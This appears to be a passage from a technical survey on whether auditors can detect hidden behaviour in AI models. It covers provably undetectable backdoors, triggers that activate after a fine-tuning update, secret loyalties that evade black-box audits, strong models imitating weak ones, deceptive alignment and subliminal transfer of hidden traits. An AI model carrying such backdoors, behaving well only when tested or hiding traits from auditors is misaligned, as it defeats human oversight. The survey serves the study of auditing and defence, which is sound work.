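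For the theorem to apply in practice, the input must be longer than the signature and have enough bits that someone can change without attracting attention. A photograph has plenty of these bits, but a loan form with a few numeric fields may not. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it doesn't by itself show that a particular signature scheme is secure at a particular key length.

### How wrong can an evaluation be?

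A company may care more about estimating how much harm a model will do in use than about telling two models apart. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves lower bounds on the error of such estimates. In the paper's setting, a hidden condition holds for at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. Loss is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't.

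A passive evaluator draws m random test inputs and estimates the deployment risk from the model's answers. Whatever the method, there is a model, either safe or unsafe, for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is at least 5δL/24 when mε is at most 1/6.

Suppose the condition holds for one test input in a million and 10% of deployment inputs, with L = 1. After 100,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no input that meets the condition. The evaluator must then give the same estimate whether the model is safe or adds ten percentage points of risk. An estimate halfway between the two is off by five points in both cases. Srivastava's formula guarantees an expected error of at least 2.3 points, about half the 4.5 points (90% of five) that this argument gives, so the formula's constant could be doubled.

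An adaptive evaluator chooses each query in light of earlier answers. Here the lower bound is

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

or at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. The proof places each possible input in the trigger set at random with probability ε, so that no query is a better choice than any other. But deployment inputs then also meet the condition with average probability ε, which is why δ no longer appears. With the numbers above, the bound is only about two in ten million. An error that small matters only if the rare failure is catastrophic.

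The gap between testing and deployment can be large only if someone who knows the condition brings it about in deployment. Srivastava proves that such a gap is possible using trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to invert only with a secret. Every deployment input meets the condition, yet an efficient evaluator has only a negligible advantage in telling the model from a safe one. The result fails if the evaluator can compute the function in the forward direction, because it can then construct a trigger. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, since its checking key can be public. If the evaluator can only query the model, a secret password creates the same gap with no cryptographic assumption.

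### Alike until the next update

Knowing a model's answer to every input isn't enough to predict how it will behave after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two networks can give the same answers to every input and still behave differently after one more step of gradient descent.

Two networks can give the same answer to every query but respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 20 and 0.05. Suppose we train both versions for one step on the input 1 with the target 0, using a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. Each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. The first network's weights become 0.99 and 0.99, so it returns about 0.98 for the input 1. The second network's weights become 19.9995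 and −0.15, so it returns about −3.

In wider networks, Bakman and colleagues can choose the rescaling so that the network gives a particular forbidden answer to a particular input after the update, even if the update data are unrelated to that input. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way grows linearly with its number of hidden neurons. The proof covers a single update of the last two layers with a known step size and squared loss, and it excludes some degenerate cases.

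Bakman and colleagues also trained two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to behave well until they were updated on 32 harmless instruction examples. On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, the altered Llama model gave safe replies 95% of the time before the update and 9% afterwards. The ordinary Llama model gave safe replies 97% of the time after the same update.

The effect depended on the update. When the examples were school mathematics problems instead, the altered Llama model still gave safe replies 92% of the time. With a step size ten times smaller, the method failed to produce models that looked safe before the update and misbehaved after it. Unlike the networks in the theorem, these language models don't match ordinary ones exactly, so more thorough testing might expose them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models.

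An auditor who is allowed to train a copy of the model can try some likely updates and test the results. But the mathematics experiment suggests that an auditor who tried the wrong update might see almost nothing.

### Is the hidden condition really never sampled?

Srivastava's bounds are only as strong as the assumption that tests almost never meet the hidden condition. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested on data with little snow but owned by someone in a snowy region. Here ε is small only because the testers overlooked snow, and they can fix the problem by adding snow to the test data. They can't do the same for a 100-bit password because they don't know what to add.

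Deployment records can also reveal behaviour that queries miss. If 10% of real inputs meet the condition, a random sample of 29 logged inputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Signed loan applications would be much rarer. If one in 10,000 carried a signature, the bank would need to sample about 30,000 for the same chance, and would then have to recognise that the signed application was wrongly approved.

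The bounds also require the model to behave exactly like a safe one whenever the condition is absent, which a trained network might not do. If each correct bit of the forty-bit trigger slightly changed the network's confidence, an auditor who could see that confidence would find the whole trigger by flipping the 100 input bits one at a time. Srivastava's extension for partial leakage doesn't resolve this problem, because it still assumes identical behaviour on all untriggered inputs. The adaptive bound in its proof also falls to zero in the case where it should match the main theorem.

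Audits of language models sometimes miss the condition that activates a hidden behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained to secretly serve a particular party's interests. One of the audits used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds test conversations with another. When auditors had the three lowest levels of background information, no black-box method detected the loyalty, and a manual check confirmed that it never became active in Petri's conversations.

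Meeting the activating condition also did not show whether a model had been trained to be loyal. When the auditors knew both the principal and the condition, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations, but an untrained model of the same size gave loyal-looking replies in 70%.

### What black-box tests can still establish

Random tests can bound how often a bad behaviour occurs on a known distribution, but they can't show that it never occurs. If a model fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution, the probability that q independent random tests all miss the failures is at most (1 − ε)^q. Angluin uses this calculation to substitute random examples for a teacher who checks hypotheses perfectly. By the same calculation, an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

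This conclusion holds for any model, even one with a signature backdoor, as long as the auditor draws the inputs independently and can recognise failures, and the model does not change during or after the tests.

Black-box tests set only a lower limit on a model's capabilities, because a model that fails a task may not have tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that no behavioural test can detect a strong model that exactly imitates a weaker one. The result assumes that the strong model can work out what the weaker one would answer.

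An upper limit on the failure rate in testing carries over to deployment only if the inputs in the two settings are similar enough. If the two distributions are within a total variation distance of 0.02, a failure rate of 0.1% in testing can become at most 2.1% in deployment. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the rate is at most 1%. These limits apply to averages over many inputs, so they don't protect against an applicant who has bought a signature. The classifier may make the wrong decision on fewer than one application in a billion and still do so every time on that applicant's application.

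## What can be hidden from someone who reads the weights?

An auditor who reads the weights can find the signature backdoor, because the network contains machinery for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this machinery fits into a network only four layers deep, which might make it harder to notice, but they could not prove that it would go undetected. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test, even one that reads every weight, has more than a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored network from a clean one. The known constructions of such backdoors either tamper with the random numbers that training starts from or scramble the finished network.

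### A secret in the random numbers

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features, a way of training a network with one hidden layer of cosines. For an input x, the network outputs the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

The learner draws every entry of the vectors g from a Gaussian distribution and the offsets b uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed. It learns only the output weights w, using any method for fitting a linear classifier.

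The dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction follows this procedure on the client's data, except that it takes the vectors g from a different source. The trainer picks a secret vector s and chooses each g so that g·s is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −12.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b is 2.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s moves the total to 5.6 and the cosine to about −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the classifier reverses its decision on any input whose sum was not extremely close to zero.

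Someone who knows s can see the pattern by computing g·s for each neuron. To anyone else, the vectors look like Gaussian noise because they lie in thin layers, as in continuous learning with errors (LWE). With 100 inputs, s has length 20, so g·s in a clean network could take any value in a range that usually runs from −40 to 40. Restricting g·s to half-integers barely changes its average and variance. Spectral tests, which can expose poisoned training data by looking for directions of unusual variance, therefore find nothing.

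The proof turns any detector into an algorithm for continuous LWE. The algorithm receives a list of vectors that are either pure noise or layered. It uses them as the first layer of a network, trains the output weights on some data, and runs the detector on the resulting network. If the detector can tell tampered networks from clean ones, its output shows which kind of vectors the list contains. An efficient detector would therefore yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard.

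The guarantee still holds if the auditor also receives the training data and the random numbers used in training, because the tampered numbers look like fair ones. To rule out tampering, the auditor would have to control or verify how the trainer generated them.

To make the trigger less conspicuous, the trainer can confine s to, say, 100 secret positions out of 10,000, so the owner of the backdoor changes only those positions. But the guarantee is then weaker, because the proof relies on continuous LWE in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. The backdoor is also easy to copy. A triggered input is always the original plus s, so anyone who sees both versions of one loan application can subtract the original from the triggered version to get s and use it on other applications.

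The theorem hides a real pattern in the weights, but knowing s may give the owner little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that an efficient attacker without the secret can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Goldwasser and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the owner's change is far smaller than ordinary adversarial examples require. A rough calculation makes the first claim plausible, since a random change of length 1 already shifts a typical cosine by about one full turn, while s has length 20. Such an attack must also work about equally often on clean networks, because anyone can check whether it succeeded, and a difference in success rates would be a test for tampering.

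Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random first-layer weights. The clean weights are again Gaussian noise, while the tampered ones vary more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this is the sparse PCA problem. There is less evidence that this problem is hard than there is for continuous LWE. When the owner adds the secret direction to an input, the numbers reaching the neurons spread out more. ReLU neurons cut off negative values, so a wider spread raises their average output. For Gaussian numbers centred on zero, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average output from 0.4 to 0.8. The owner can use this to push the network's output up.

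### Scrambling the finished network

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, rewrites a circuit (a program built from simple logical operations) as a scrambled circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from well-studied assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve efficiently.

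The iO guarantee does not directly hide the signature backdoor, because the clean and backdoored circuits give different outputs on signed inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues noted this problem and left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), achieved both properties for networks that developers obfuscate before release. An honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, applies iO, and converts the result back into a network. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest developer follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before applying iO.

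The trigger uses a pseudorandom generator, which might stretch 128 bits into 256. The backdoored circuit stores a 256-bit string that the developer made by running the generator on a secret 128-bit seed. The backdoor activates only if the least significant bits of the input contain both a seed that produces the stored string and a valid signature. Otherwise the circuit behaves normally.

The proof replaces the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient test can detect this change, because such a test could also tell the generator's output from random bits. At most one in 2¹²⁸ strings of 256 bits is an output of the generator, so a truly random string almost certainly has no seed. Without a seed, the backdoor can never open, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as the clean one. If the honest developer pads the clean circuit to the same size, iO makes the scrambled versions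 of these two circuits indistinguishable. The original backdoored circuit, once scrambled, is therefore also indistinguishable from the scrambled clean one.

An attacker needs a way to generate backdoor locks that are hard on average, which pseudorandom generators provide. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that locking the backdoor with a hard-to-solve logical formula, and putting an unsolvable formula in the honest network, does not work because the hardness of such formulas is a worst-case property.

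The result covers any network whose output changes at a bounded rate. With arbitrarily small changes to each input value, the attacker can bring the output arbitrarily close to a chosen value. Text has no insignificant digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic method, which hides a secret code in an ordinary-looking prompt. The delivered model then contains a second, malicious model that stays dormant until the code appears. This version omits the signature, so someone who learns the code can reuse it.

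Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a network, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. Suppose an honest developer obfuscates a robust network, meaning one with no adversarial examples. An efficient certifier that approves this network would approve a backdoored version almost as often, even though an attacker can change the backdoored network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. A reliable certifier would therefore have to reject every obfuscated network, even a robust one.

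### A trigger that no efficient defender can flag

An auditor may be unable to tell whether a network has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues prove that detecting the trigger when it arrives can also be infeasible. If one-way functions and iO exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. In their game between attacker and defender, the attacker has a strategy against which an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than a coin flip.

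The strategy uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function's outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. If the function is also puncturable, the attacker can use the key and a chosen input x* to compute a punctured key, which gives the right output everywhere except at x*. Someone who has only the punctured key cannot predict the output at x* better than chance. Puncturable pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function.

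The original function f is a scrambled program that evaluates the pseudorandom function with a random key. After the game draws the trigger x*, the attacker prepares the backdoored function f*, a scrambled program that uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it returns a hardcoded wrong answer. With 100-bit inputs, f and f* disagree on one input out of about 10³⁰.

The defender must distinguish f with a random input x from f* with the trigger x*. The proof gets from the first pair to the second in three steps:

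1. Replace x with x*. The attacker fixed f before the game drew x*, and both inputs are uniformly random. The pair (f, x*) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (f, x).
2. Replace f with a scrambled program that uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for x* written in. This program computes the same function as f, so iO hides the change.
3. Replace the correct answer with the wrong one, which turns the program into f*. To someone with only the punctured key, the correct answer looks like a coin flip, so they can't tell whether the program contains the correct bit or its opposite.

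A defender's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages at the three steps. The first is zero and the other two are negligible, so the total is negligible.

A defender with unlimited time would win by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit keys, finding the one that matches the program on other inputs, and seeing that the program gives the wrong answer at x*.

The theorem shows that the class contains some functions that nobody can defend efficiently. These functions are unusual because their outputs look random, so a defender who tries to relearn the function learns nothing about what the answer at x* should be. A loan classifier is much more predictable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of only logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these shallower circuits, so they might be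 the missing natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing does not reliably reveal

The constructions so far protect a backdoor only from efficient auditors. The one by Bogdanov and colleagues limits what an auditor can detect with any amount of computing. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies n inputs by a table of Gaussian random numbers to produce m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this table.
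- The later layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The clean model is the same network with an untampered first layer.

Suppose one row of the table contains the weights 0.9, −0.3, 1.5 and 0.3, and the secret string is +1, −1, −1, +1. Multiplying each weight by the matching entry of the string and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.5 + 0.3 = 0, so adding the string to any input leaves this row's output unchanged. With four weights, anyone could find the string by trying all 16 possibilities. In a real network, the same string has to give a sum of nearly zero in all m rows.

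Suppose n is 10,000 and m is 100, so n/m = 100. Adding a random string of plus and minus ones to an input typically changes each first-layer output by about √n, or 100. The planted string changes each output by only about 100/2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻²⁸. The best known efficient algorithm finds strings that change each output by about 10, ignoring constant factors. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find a string that changes the outputs by nearly as little as the planted one does.

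Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing two distances. One is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two different inputs, and the other is the difference that the owner achieves. The ratio is at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

up to smaller factors, where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, which leaves 10²⁷/β.

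Adding layers can use up this margin. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so each layer can multiply β by 100. With ten such layers the guaranteed strength falls to about 10⁷, and with 14 the guarantee disappears. The proof also assumes that weights can have as many digits as necessary. Cancelling to 10⁻²⁸ takes about 30 digits, while networks usually store seven or fewer.

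Choosing the string first slightly changes the distribution of the weights. A table with twice as many nearly cancelling strings is twice as likely to come up, because the trainer could have started from any of them. The proof shows that almost all Gaussian tables have nearly the same number of these strings. The distributions of clean and tampered networks therefore differ by only about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

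For n/m = 100 this is about 0.1, which is not negligible, and it only halves when n/m quadruples. An efficient test can come close to the limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, the total for clean networks averages one million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Tampering lowers it by about 100, because the weights have almost no component along the secret string. The resulting advantage of about 0.03 is almost useless for judging a single network. But if a trainer supplied 2,000 networks that were either all clean or all tampered, tampering would lower their average total by about three standard errors.

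A distance of 0.1 between clean and tampered networks could also have undermined the claim that outsiders can't find colliding inputs, meaning different inputs with almost the same output. The lattice assumption covers only clean networks, so an attack that never works on those might still work on 10% of tampered ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out with a stricter measure of distance, the Rényi divergence. Their bound implies that an attack that succeeds on 1% of tampered networks must succeed on at least roughly 0.01% of clean ones, and under the lattice assumption even that rate is impossible as the networks grow.

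With 2ⁿ possible strings, a clean table very probably has some that cancel about as well as the planted one, so the trainer hides only their knowledge of such a string. Finding that the trainer has one would be strong evidence of tampering, because honest training does not give the trainer such a string and nobody can efficiently compute one afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use the string benignly, by revealing it to prove that they trained the network. Anyone can check the string with two queries.

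The owner has less power here than in the bank example. The backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, but it does not let the owner choose the answer. This could help someone deceive a system that compares images, for instance, but would not by itself turn a rejected loan into an approved one.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a demonstration network that converts pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. It has 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that size. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, they planted strings that cancelled to around 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms got no closer to zero than 0.03. The planted strings cancel far more exactly than any in a clean table of the same size, so an auditor with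 unlimited time could recognise the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient auditors could not recognise it, although lattice reduction can recover a string that cancels too exactly.

### Which honest network?

These theorems compare tampered networks with honest ones that differ from most networks in use. The cosine, ReLU and Gaussian constructions all need a random first layer that training doesn't change. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the later layers also can't output fewer values than they take in. That rules out most classifiers, since one with ten categories usually ends in ten outputs. Obfuscation works with almost any trained network, but only if honest developers obfuscate theirs too. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known methods as far from practical.

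A client can influence which comparison applies. If the bank specifies an ordinary training procedure, it can object to any network this procedure would not have produced. If it leaves the choice to the firm, the firm can pick a procedure that makes hiding easy and give a respectable reason for it. For example, it could point out that a random first layer that compresses its input reduces the number of parameters, or that obfuscation protects trade secrets.

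In 2026 other researchers proposed related backdoors for more practical image classifiers, including pretrained ones, supported by computational hardness assumptions or by experiments.

Ordinary training changes every layer, but it would not make tampering with the starting weights easier to detect. If an auditor had an efficient test for telling tampered networks from clean ones after training, the auditor could also efficiently detect tampering in the starting weights by training the network and then running the test. However, gradient descent might disable the backdoor by disturbing the secret relation between the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their white-box backdoors can survive it.

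## Does ordinary training hide structure that nobody planted?

In each of these backdoor constructions, a trainer picks a secret and builds the model around it. Nobody does this in ordinary training. If ordinary training can still produce structure that efficient auditors can't detect, honest developers could unknowingly release models with hidden rules or objectives.

### The trace in the data

A learner that works from averages can respond to a pattern only if the pattern changes at least one of those averages. Suppose someone trains a network on the real data, then trains it again from scratch with the same random numbers on a copy of the data without the pattern. If every average is the same in both runs, every weight is too. So if the finished networks differ, at least one average differed, and an auditor with training access can rerun both trainings to find the first step where this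 happened.

A cruder version of this argument applies to every kind of learner, including the synthetic networks that exceed the statistical-query limit. If a network predicts labels it hasn't seen with 90% accuracy, those labels can't be coin flips. Training the network and measuring its accuracy therefore tests for a pattern in the data, and an auditor with the same data and as much computing power as the trainer can run that test.

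The same reasoning shows that ordinary training can't pick up the strongest kind of hidden structure from examples. A network that learned to predict a pseudorandom function without its key would break the function, so if one-way functions exist, no efficient training procedure can produce such a network from examples alone. Someone who has the key has to put the function in. (A model trained on text might still learn a published cipher from its description, but then the auditor can read the description too.)

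Bogdanov and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the same. Cryptographic systems almost always come from careful design, and small changes can destroy their security. Most rely on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, which networks trained on noisy data don't easily express.

### How much structure can a limited learner extract?

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a way to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

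|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures its learnable structure, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that still looks random.

The generator described earlier stretches 100 random bits into 200, so an observer with unlimited time needs only the 100 starting bits to describe its output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, such output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, which means it looks like nearly 200 random bits with almost nothing to learn.

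Their experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules:

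- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern just moves sideways and flips. The models learned this almost at once, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Rule 30 sets a cell to 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both. The models made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity close to zero.
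- Rule 54 is the same except that the cell itself and its left neighbour swap roles. The loss kept falling slowly as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

The programs for rules 30 and 54 are equally short and run equally fast, but a network can't learn from rule 30's data, while it keeps learning from rule 54's.

An auditor with a record of the training loss can roughly estimate how much structure a model has learned by measuring the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic, and their more rigorous one usually gives a figure several times smaller. Neither method identifies what the model learned.

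Another of their experiments suggests that an auditor can't understand a model just by studying where its data came from. A network that had to predict the outcome of many steps of rule 54 directly didn't have enough compute to simulate each step. As its compute increased, it seems to have learned more and more shortcuts for predicting how patterns travel along the row and collide. A second network, which could write out the intermediate rows, did worse at first, but past a certain amount of compute it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the rule itself. Someone who knew the one-line rule behind the data would not have guessed the first network's shortcuts.

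### What the trace doesn't cover

Checking many averages takes relatively few extra examples. A network with a million weights that trains for 100,000 steps computes 100 billion averages. If all of them were noise, the largest error would be almost seven standard errors. An auditor who checks every average therefore needs only about twelve times as many examples as one who knows which average matters and uses a threshold of two standard errors.

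Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult. Real text is full of legitimate structure, so it differs from noise in nearly every average a network computes. To isolate a hidden objective, the auditor would need a copy of the data that lacks only whatever gave rise to that objective, and making this copy requires a good guess about the cause.

A larger gap concerns inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose the parity network trains only on strings whose last bit is 0. The gradient for each weight applied to this bit is multiplied by 0, so these weights keep their random starting values. How the network treats strings ending in 1 then depends on those values, and nobody can predict it by measuring the data. An auditor would soon notice that the last bit never varies, but in a language model's training data, far too many conditions never occur for anyone to list them.

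A model's behaviour can also combine things it learned separately. It might learn to recognise tests by reading articles about AI evaluation, and learn to pursue some goal from its rewards. Each would leave a trace, but the model could then behave well only during tests, even if no training example had shown it doing so.

Some hard-to-find structure can come from the random starting weights instead of the data, without anyone planting it. If certain lattice problems are hard, a random first layer that compresses its input has collisions (pairs of different inputs that give the same output) that no efficient algorithm can find. But these collisions exist before training begins, and they do no harm unless someone finds one.

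Finally, a network can be hard to read without any cryptographic guarantee. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction based on indistinguishability obfuscation. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, and point out that reverse engineering such networks is still a research problem. Auditors may get better at reading such networks, since no hardness assumption rules this out, but that doesn't help someone who has to approve a model now.

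### A trigger that nobody picks

Christiano and colleagues meant their game between attacker and defender as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it seems to be in training. The game lets the defender wait for the trigger, which fits the analogy because a developer can monitor a model in use and change it. But the game also draws the trigger at random, whereas in deceptive alignment nobody draws one, and the bad behaviour has to arise from the network's architecture and its training data. The defences based on relearning therefore lose their guarantee, because a relearned copy comes from a similar process and could go wrong on the same inputs.

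The lack of an attacker also helps the auditor, because nobody is keeping a key secret. In the obfuscation construction, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer for any input and compare it with the program's answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of the whole training process, including the data, might similarly be enough to find the trigger in a deceptive model. They propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made. Nobody has shown that a training record is enough. A key is short and gives an answer for every input, while a training record contains trillions of numbers and no instructions for using them to find the trigger.

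### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is the best-studied case of training that gives a model a trait its developers would not expect from the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the standard experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
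2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more by changing the size of the small add-on they trained instead of the full weights.

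Their results include a trigger that nobody designed. They trained some students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the model as ChatGPT. In one setting, 97.9% of the students' answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same instruction, but only 0.9% did with Qwen's default instruction. An auditor who tested only with the default instruction would have found nothing unusual.

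Cloud and colleagues used a small digit classifier to explain why shared starting weights matter. The network had some extra outputs with no assigned purpose. They trained a teacher network to classify images of digits, then trained a student network only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit, but if it had started from the same weights as the teacher, it could classify digits far better than chance.

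The reason is simple for small changes. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights by a vector δ. The extra output then changes by J·δ, where J lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. If a student with the same starting weights is trained to match this output, its weights move along J by an amount proportional to J·δ. Its progress in the teacher's direction is then proportional to (J·δ)², which can't be negative. For example, if δ is (3, 1) and J is (1, 1), the output changes by 4, and the student moves along (4, 4), whose dot product with δ is 16. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their sensitivities differ, and the dot product can have either sign.

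Large language models follow this pattern only loosely. Tang and colleagues found much stronger transfer between identical models. They also varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. In small Pythia models, 47% of students with the same starting weights as the teacher but a different data order showed a stronger preference than any control student, compared with 16% of students with different starting weights but the same data order. In OLMo models, however, sharing the training text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

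Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

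Researchers disagree about how robust this transfer is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found that it needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain SGD, which is not adaptive, so neither finding holds in general.

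### When can an auditor see the transfer?

The numbers contain a measurable trace, though they look random to a person, and in some models their frequencies carry much of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then drew new numbers independently at those frequencies. Training on these artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

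Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the hidden preference in words. They prove that, under mild conditions, the teacher's instruction predicts the teacher's unfiltered output better than any other instruction does. An auditor with the data and the original model can therefore search for the instruction that best predicts the data. In their tests, the true instruction reduced the average prediction loss from 0.523 to 0.410. Their method, SALVE, finds a list of numerical inputs that lowers the loss, then asks the model to put it into words. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

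Seven other search methods never identified the animal from the same data, although most had at least as much computing time. This is good evidence that a trace can be present and still be hard to find. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem with looking inside the model. The original model's activity on the data showed no sign of the preference. Its gradients sometimes did, but not when the teacher's preference came from an instruction. The researchers think they would probably have missed the signals if they hadn't known the right directions beforehand.

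SALVE also worked on data from which the student learned no preference. An auditor can therefore find a trace that the student didn't pick up, so testing the student isn't enough to show that the data are clean. Some of these datasets did pass on the preference when Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student.

An auditor without the data may still have the finished student and the model it started from. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that needs no prior idea of the trait. However, STIFLE assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, and the paper leaves trigger-dependent behaviour for later work.

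*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares cases in which different audits work. In the small digit network, an auditor can use the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's total change to predict the transfer before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise, this test ranked a case with transfer above a case without it 99.7% of the time.

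The same test is unreliable for language models that acquire a preference for a single word. Madl excluded the word from training, but its probability still rose from below 0.01% to about 50% in one model, because similar words (such as "eight" and "nine" for "seven") carried the signal. This preference is easy to find afterwards. A scan for words that had become much more likely than in students trained without the preference put the right word among the top five in all 32 students tested in each of two model families.

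Madl's hardest case was sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with a user's claim even when it is false. The student trained on prompts that contained factual claims, with words of agreement and correction excluded from the loss. It acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits failed to catch this in two model families. The scan did detect something odd, but none of the words it flagged explained the behaviour, and editing them out changed nothing. Four failed audits don't show that every efficient audit would fail. Madl could also measure the behaviour easily by asking the model about false claims, and an auditor who suspected sycophancy would do the same.

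### What would count as an example?

A convincing example of undetectable structure that nobody planted would have to come from an ordinary training procedure, with no secret in the data, the architecture or the random numbers. It would also need a clean comparison, such as a model trained by the same procedure without part of the data, so that a detector has two things to tell apart.

The researchers would then have to show that the structure exists, for instance by producing an input that triggers it. They would have to find this input in a way that an efficient auditor couldn't, such as through exhaustive search or a failure in actual use. Finally, they would need a reason to believe that every efficient test fails at the stated level of access, such as a reduction from a problem believed to be hard.

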